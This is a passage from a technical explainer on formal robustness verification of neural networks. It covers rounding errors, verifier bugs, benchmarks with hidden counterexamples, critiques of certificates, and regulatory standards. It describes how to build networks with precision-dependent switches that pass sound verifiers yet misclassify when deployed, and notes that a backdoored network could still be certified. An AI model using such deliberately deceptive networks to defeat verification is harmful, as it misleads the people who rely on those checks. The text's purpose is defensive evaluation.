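The exact value is 0.5, so the correct answer is A. A program that adds from left to right in single precision rounds away the 1, gets −0.5 and returns B. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.5 and returns A. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 0.5 in either order.

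Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore assign each input a set of possible outputs, covering every order of operations the hardware and software might use. They call a verifier practically sound if its bounds cover this whole set, and they prove that correct bounds on the exact output do not guarantee this.

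Rounding errors are usually much smaller than in this example. A standard result says that, whatever the order, the error in adding n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of their absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 in single precision. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is 0.024, and the actual error is usually far below it. The sign of the margin can therefore change only when the margin is close to zero. But a search for the largest certifiable radius stops where the proved margin reaches zero, so the certificates it produces leave almost no room for rounding.

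### Verified networks that give wrong answers

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They found inputs within a radius certified by a complete verifier that the network misclassified when it ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Jin and colleagues later used rounding errors to attack linear classifiers, where the certified radius comes from an exact formula. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues targeted the verifier's own arithmetic by designing a network that causes numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues note that sound verifiers based on bound propagation don't have this weakness.

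Szász and colleagues' own attack does work against such verifiers, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack uses networks that behave differently depending on where they run. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, so a neuron that computes it can act as a switch that later layers use to swap the scores of two classes. Other switches respond to the order of operations. The network behaves normally in exact arithmetic but can misclassify most inputs in the environment the attacker chose. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed program doesn't use it.

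Someone has to build such a switch deliberately, so it matters mainly to people who receive a network from a supplier they don't trust. Accidental rounding errors can affect any network, but only on inputs near the decision boundary.

### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding protects a verifier from its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up whenever they fall between two representable numbers. In the example above, adding from left to right with outward rounding gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, which contains both the exact value and the program's result. But a verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets exactly 0.5 and proves that the answer is A, while a program that adds from left to right outputs B. Outward rounding therefore ensures that a certificate holds for the deployed program only if the verifier accounts for the order in which the program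 adds. Checking every order is impractical, since there are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers.

Outward rounding can also be hard to combine with fast hardware. PyRAT's developers describe the verifier as sound under floating-point rounding on ordinary processors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it competed on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025. In 2026 it competed on a machine with one, so some of its proofs from that year may lack this guarantee.

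A safety allowance covers every order at once. For the four numbers in the example, the error formula gives a limit of about 6. The lead is only 0.5, so a verifier that subtracts the allowance would refuse to certify the answer. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, suppose rounding can change each score by at most e. The computed margin m can then be too large by 2e at the original input, and the program can lose another 2e at the changed input, which leaves a certified radius of

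(m − 4e) / (√2 · L).

With m = 0.4 and L = 1, an error of 0.001 per score reduces the radius from 0.283 to 0.280, but an error of 0.05 halves the original radius. The hard part is proving that a value of e holds throughout the ball, because errors from early layers pass through all the later ones.

The third option is to choose one fixed way for the deployed program to do its arithmetic and verify that arithmetic exactly. The program can perform its operations in the same order on every run, though this usually makes it slower. It can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores values as whole-number multiples of a small step. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic promising for practically sound verification because its rounding error has a known limit. However, converting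 a network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its function and may lower its accuracy, and the verifier has to account for every rounding step.

### Low precision in large models

Large models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range as single precision but keeps only 8 binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Hu and colleagues trained their Lipschitz-bounded networks of one and two billion parameters in this format. An earlier design, LiResNet, occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so they trained it in single precision.

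Small rounding errors are harder to notice than overflow. The certificate for these networks assumes that every matrix is exactly orthogonal, but rounding the entries makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. If each of 32 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be 1.03 and every certified radius would have to shrink by about 3%. One can correct the radii by measuring the Lipschitz constants of the stored matrices.

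Rounding the values that pass between layers is a bigger problem for a proof. A 224 × 224 colour image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 194. Suppose 32 layers preserve this length and each rounds its output once. In bfloat16, one rounding can move the output by up to 0.4% of its length, or 0.76. Later layers carry the error forward without magnifying it, so the total could reach 24. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, so allowing for the worst-case error would leave no certificate. In single precision the same calculation gives 0.0004, which is negligible, although it leaves out the rounding inside each layer's sums.

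In practice, rounding errors mostly cancel, so the bfloat16 network may well give the same answers as the exact one, but we can't assume this in a proof. Training in bfloat16 isn't a problem, because we can evaluate and certify the finished network in a more precise format. The deployed program must then use that format too, which makes it somewhat slower than it would be in bfloat16.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

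Exposing a verifier that wrongly reports "holds" requires a test case with a known adversarial example. Ordinary cases are often too easy, because verifiers usually run an attack first and find the example before attempting a proof. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to have adversarial examples that attacks miss.

They chose a random point near the edge of each ball and trained the network to misclassify it while correctly classifying the points that PGD found in the rest of the ball. These goals conflict, so the first part of the loss had no further effect once the wrong class led by 0.01, and the second part used attack points from the last 300 passes through the data instead of only the latest. Finally, they discarded every planted example in a ball where AutoAttack or PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. This left 206 hidden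 planted examples in 26 networks. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

The test found errors in three established verifiers. On one network with nine hidden examples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly certified all nine cases as robust. Both tools computed bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. For layers that average values over a sliding window, the library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window didn't. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The 2023 version of the third verifier, Marabou, wrongly certified 19 of 20 cases on two small vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

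That version of Marabou had also reported proofs for every property in the vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023, and the organisers later found its results unsound. The benchmark could not reveal the error because no participant found a counterexample in it. Under the competition's rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but "holds" counts as correct unless someone finds a counterexample. A program that always answered "holds" would therefore get full marks on this benchmark. It would score −3,280 on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 33 of the 200 properties.

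### Incorrect results in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 used a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties on two networks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report, along with each tool's penalties over all 3,373 properties in the main track.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties on SoundnessBench | Penalties in the main track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
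| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 94 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples only with a PGD attack, found none, so the planted examples were still hidden from an ordinary attack. The two strongest verifiers found most of them. α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples than Vibecheck but ranked below it on this benchmark because of a single penalty.

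Among the other tools, Agate had 955 penalties in the main track, nnenum 58, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. These counts combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, and only a false "holds" is a false certificate. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them. The published totals don't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties came from false proofs, or whether α,β-CROWN's single penalty did. A low count is reassuring only on benchmarks that contain counterexamples. Besides SoundnessBench, the competition included sat_relu, whose designers knew from the underlying logical formulas that 50 properties hold and 50 do not.

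### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. In the two-input network from the first section, the answer at (0, 0) changes at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, so a proof at radius 0.49999 is correct. The point (0.5, 0) is only 0.00001 outside that ball, so a tolerance could let it count as a counterexample. The proof and the counterexample would then both count as correct, even though they contradict each other.

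Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's answer of "holds". If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used against other tools. For example, the input (0.49999, 0) lies inside the ball and has a score of 0.00002, so it would fall into the second category and the correct proof would stand.

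Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid on one system but not another. Fixing the software version makes the competition's verdict reproducible, but a deployed program that differs from the reference could still give a different answer.

### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers record a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, so the user has to trust only the checker. For the small network at (0, 0) and radius 0.4, such a proof could list the same four on/off patterns as the exact calculation and give the multipliers needed to rule them out. With both ReLUs on, an adversarial example needs 2·x1 ≥ 1, but multiplying the limit x1 ≤ 0.4 by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 0.8. The checker confirms that the four patterns cover every case and repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions.

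Checking a case takes much less work than finding its multipliers, but a large proof has many cases. With a million cases and 1,000 8-byte multipliers per case, the file would take up 8 gigabytes. Bound propagation suits this approach because its bounds are valid even if the verifier tuned the slopes and multipliers poorly, so a checker could take these values from the verifier and recompute only the final bounds.

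Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods each work with a specific verifier, so they can't test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually concerns the network in exact arithmetic, so applying it to the deployed program still requires an allowance for rounding.

### What to check when handed a certificate

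- Confirm that the weights, preprocessing and input scale in the proof match the deployed program.
- Ask which number format and software the program uses, and whether the proof covers every order of operations it might use.
- Compare the proved lower bound on the margin with the possible rounding error. If the error could be larger, treat the certificate as unproved.
- Attack the deployed program itself within the certified radius. A single success refutes the certificate.
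- Find out whether anyone has tested the verifier on hidden counterexamples in networks with the same types of layers.
- Repeat the verification with a tool that doesn't share the first one's libraries. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT meant little while both relied on the same faulty code.
- If the verifier produced a proof file, run an independent checker on it.

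## Judging what a certificate says about security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a system may still be no more secure when its certificate passes all of these checks and everyone agrees that the norm and radius are sensible. They write that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept the mathematics but object to researchers presenting it as a guarantee against adversarial manipulation.

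### The argument

Their case has five steps:

1. A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer.
2. It does not show that the present answer is right.
3. An adversarial example is an input like any other, so it can have a certificate too.
4. A certificate therefore can't show whether someone has already altered the input.
5. An attacker who sees the certified radii learns where adversarial examples cannot be, which makes them easier to find.

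Step 1 follows from the definition of r*(x). Papers often describe the bound as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is correct only if the classifier is right about the original input. Researchers can check this on labeled test images, but the inputs to a deployed system arrive without labels.

Cullen and colleagues imagine a randomized classifier that outputs the same class with 75% probability on every input. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each input at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34, even though the classifier ignores its input.

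*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) provides the evidence for step 3. They altered images in ways that are hard to notice but large in the certified norm, so that a smoothed classifier gave the wrong label on nearly all noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average certified radii than the originals at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for the originals.

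On ImageNet, the altered images had slightly larger radii at the lowest noise level (0.31 compared with 0.30) but much smaller ones at σ = 0.5 (0.38 compared with 0.61) and σ = 1. To save time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only 10 of the 999 possible wrong labels, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The CIFAR-10 results show that an attacker can reverse the tendency.

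For step 5, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack guided by certified radii that found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The certificates still hold, because the attack can't find an adversarial example inside a certified ball. The attack brings the upper bound closer to the true distance, so it also helps in measuring that distance. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would hinder outsiders, but anyone who has the network's weights and the noise level can compute the radii.

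### What an attacker inside the radius can't do

Certified accuracy partly addresses this argument because it counts only inputs that the classifier gets right. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier that ignores its input has a certified accuracy of 10%, however many certificates it receives. But certified accuracy describes the classifier as a whole and doesn't show whether its answer to a particular new input is right. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label while the system is running, and that no current method comes close to providing it.

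Another reply is that if an attacker starts from a correctly classified image with a certified radius R and can only make changes smaller than R, the attack will fail whatever method the attacker uses, even one that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept that the classifier's answer stays constant here, but object that it may be wrong and that the system still can't detect whether an attack took place.

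Their objection is correct, but a certificate can still limit the effect of an alteration that has already happened. A deployed system receives an image x′, which may be an altered version of some original x. If x′ has a certified radius R and the change was smaller than R, then x lies inside the certified ball around x′, so the classifier must give both images the same answer. This holds even though the system can't detect whether the image was altered.

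| Answer | Input received | What a certified radius R adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | clean | No change smaller than R could have caused an error. |
| right | altered | If the change was smaller than R, the original got the same answer. |
| wrong | clean | The classifier repeats its mistake under every change smaller than R. |
| wrong | altered | If the change was smaller than R, the classifier was already wrong about the original. A larger change may have caused the error. |

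The user sees the answer and the radius but not which row applies. Ghiasi and colleagues' images belong in the last row because the changes are larger than R, and they note that the certificates remain technically correct. The certified balls around the original and altered images have different labels, so they can't overlap, and the change must be at least as long as the sum of the two radii. In one ImageNet example, the radii are 0.13 and 0.24, so the change has an ℓ2 length of at least 0.37. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii add up to 1.12.

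A system could use this by answering only when the certified radius exceeds ε, the largest change its designers expect from an attacker. An attacker within that limit could not then cause a wrong answer on an image that the classifier originally got right, but could still cause refusals. The radius given by a Lipschitz certificate, or by a smoothing certificate based on exact vote shares, shrinks by at most the size of the change, so with these certificates an image whose radius is above 2ε is safe from refusals too. With ε = 0.25, an image certified at 0.6 keeps a radius of at least 0.35 after any change within the limit, whereas one certified at 0.3 could drop to 0.05 and be refused.

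Cullen and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. If attackers are limited to ε, a certificate larger than ε rules out a successful attack on an image the classifier originally got right. A missing certificate is harder to interpret, since an incomplete verifier may have failed to certify a robust input. It is a good reason to ask a person to look at the image, but weak evidence of an attack.

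Much therefore depends on whether real attackers have such a limit. The objections to norm balls in "Choosing the norm and the radius" are reasons to doubt that they do. Cullen and colleagues also expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent, so that they neglect other protections. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can become advertising material. The prediction is plausible, but testing it would take studies of how users of certified systems behave.

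### From test images to new ones

A certificate holds for one input and the ball around it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), international standard 24029-2, distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, and proving it, which requires formal analysis. ISO/IEC (2023) also warns that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". Certified accuracy combines proof with statistics, since each certificate is a proof, but the share of certified images in a sample only estimates the share among all the images the sample represents.

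Suppose a classifier is right and certified at the chosen radius on 412 of 1,000 test images. The estimated certified accuracy is 41.2%, with a standard error of

√(0.412 × 0.588 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0156.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 38.1% to 44.3%. With 41 successes in 100 images, the interval would run from about 31% to 51%. False certificates matter much less than sampling error here, since smoothing's usual 0.1% limit on their probability allows at most one on average.

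The interval assumes the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. A thousand frames from ten videos contain much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs, so the interval would understate the uncertainty. The interval is also too optimistic if the developers used the same images to choose among several networks, because the chosen network's score may be partly due to luck.

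A user who receives a certificate for a new image needs to know how often certified answers are right. If the classifier certified 430 of the 1,000 images and was right about 412 of those, a certified answer is right about 96% of the time on unaltered images from the same source. This rate can't be calculated from certified accuracy alone, so it helps to report both counts. The 96% doesn't apply to images chosen by an attacker who can exceed the radius, because that attacker can deliberately choose images that the classifier certifies but gets wrong.

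Changes in the data can move certified accuracy far outside the interval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of the standard's third part, on statistical methods, gives the example of a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women but used in a setting where 80% of speakers are men. Suppose the 1,000 test inputs were recordings, and the classifier was right and certified on 300 of the 500 by women and 112 of the 500 by men. The overall figure is again 41.2%. With 80% men, it becomes

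0.8 × 22.4% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 29.9%.

Testing more recordings with the original mix would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the new mix is known, one can reweight the groups, as here. If the system starts to receive a kind of input that was not in the test set, the old results give no estimate for it. The draft therefore requires users to collect representative data regularly during operation and test it against the original thresholds, more often when the risk is higher. Certificates computed for the new inputs are still valid, because their proofs don't depend on where the inputs came from.

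### What a regulator or assessor can use

The word "certificate" is misleading in a legal setting. Siedel and colleagues note that certifying a classifier's robustness is unrelated to product certification by official bodies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention a norm, a radius or a proof, and it sets no numerical threshold. A provider could offer certified accuracy as evidence, but the article doesn't require it.

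These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The standards matter because a system that follows harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard had been published there, on quality management.

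CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, May 2026) is meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Its introduction says that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more useful to someone reading a certificate, although following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The standard requires a "stability criterion" to define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property expected to hold. For a robustness certificate, these are the ball around the image, the class labels, and the requirement that the label stay the same. To compare networks accurately, an assessor must check that they perform the same task and that the criterion covers the same domain and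 proves the same objective. This rules out comparing one network's certified accuracy at 2/255 with another's at 8/255.

The standard also says that a stability criterion applies to a whole domain, not just to a set of examples such as the validation data. The 430 certificates in the example above establish stability only in 430 balls, but an assessor probably wants to know whether the system is stable for every photograph it might receive. When a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, as with the five inputs of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a proof can come much closer to covering the intended domain.

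An assessor can therefore accept a sound certificate as proof of what happens inside the stated balls, but should ask for other evidence about everything else. Article 15 also lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality, and a certificate protects against none of these. For example, a network with a hidden trigger planted during training could still be certified on ordinary images if adding the trigger moves each image outside its ball.

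### Writing and reading a distance claim

A complete claim about certified distance can fit in one paragraph. Here is a model, using the example of 412 images out of 1,000:

> The classifier gave the correct label with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5 on 412 of 1,000 images drawn at random from the test set (41.2%, 95% confidence interval 38.1% to 44.3%). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The certified classifier is the majority vote of network N over normal noise with σ = 0.5, and the result does not apply to N alone. We used randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. The program generates noise in single precision, while the proof assumes exact normal noise.

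The same radius can mean very different things depending on how the inputs are scaled. A radius of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255 is only 0.002 on the scale used here. Many programs also divide pixel values by a constant before passing them to the network. If that constant is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 measured after the division is 0.125 before it. Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report the time and memory needed and how far the work can run in parallel, so that users can judge whether they have the resources to run the method.

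The table applies the model to two published results: Tjeng and colleagues' exact test of an MNIST network at radius 0.1, and the CLEVER scores that Siedel and colleagues computed for a CIFAR-10 network trained with random noise.

| Item | Tjeng and colleagues | Siedel and colleagues (CLEVER) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | one convolutional network, without a vote | one network, without a vote |
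| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 0.1 | ℓ∞, mean score 0.0128 |
| Input scaling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Certified accuracy | 95.62% of 10,000 images | none |
| Method | complete verifier, no image undecided | extrapolation from sampled gradients |
| Error probability | zero in exact arithmetic | unknown |
| Arithmetic | the solver's rounding could matter | irrelevant without a proof |

Tjeng and colleagues' claim is well supported. Allowing for sampling error, the certified accuracy for similar digits is between about 95.2% and 96.0%, and the main technical doubt is the solver's rounding. But it is a narrow security claim, because it covers only handwritten digits and attackers who change no pixel by more than 0.1.

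Siedel and colleagues call CLEVER a "robustness certification approach", but the method gives no guarantees, as they say in the same passage. A careful reader of the whole paper would therefore not be misled. Someone who saw only the word "certification" might take 0.0128 for a safe radius, although known adversarial examples contradicted 54% of the scores.
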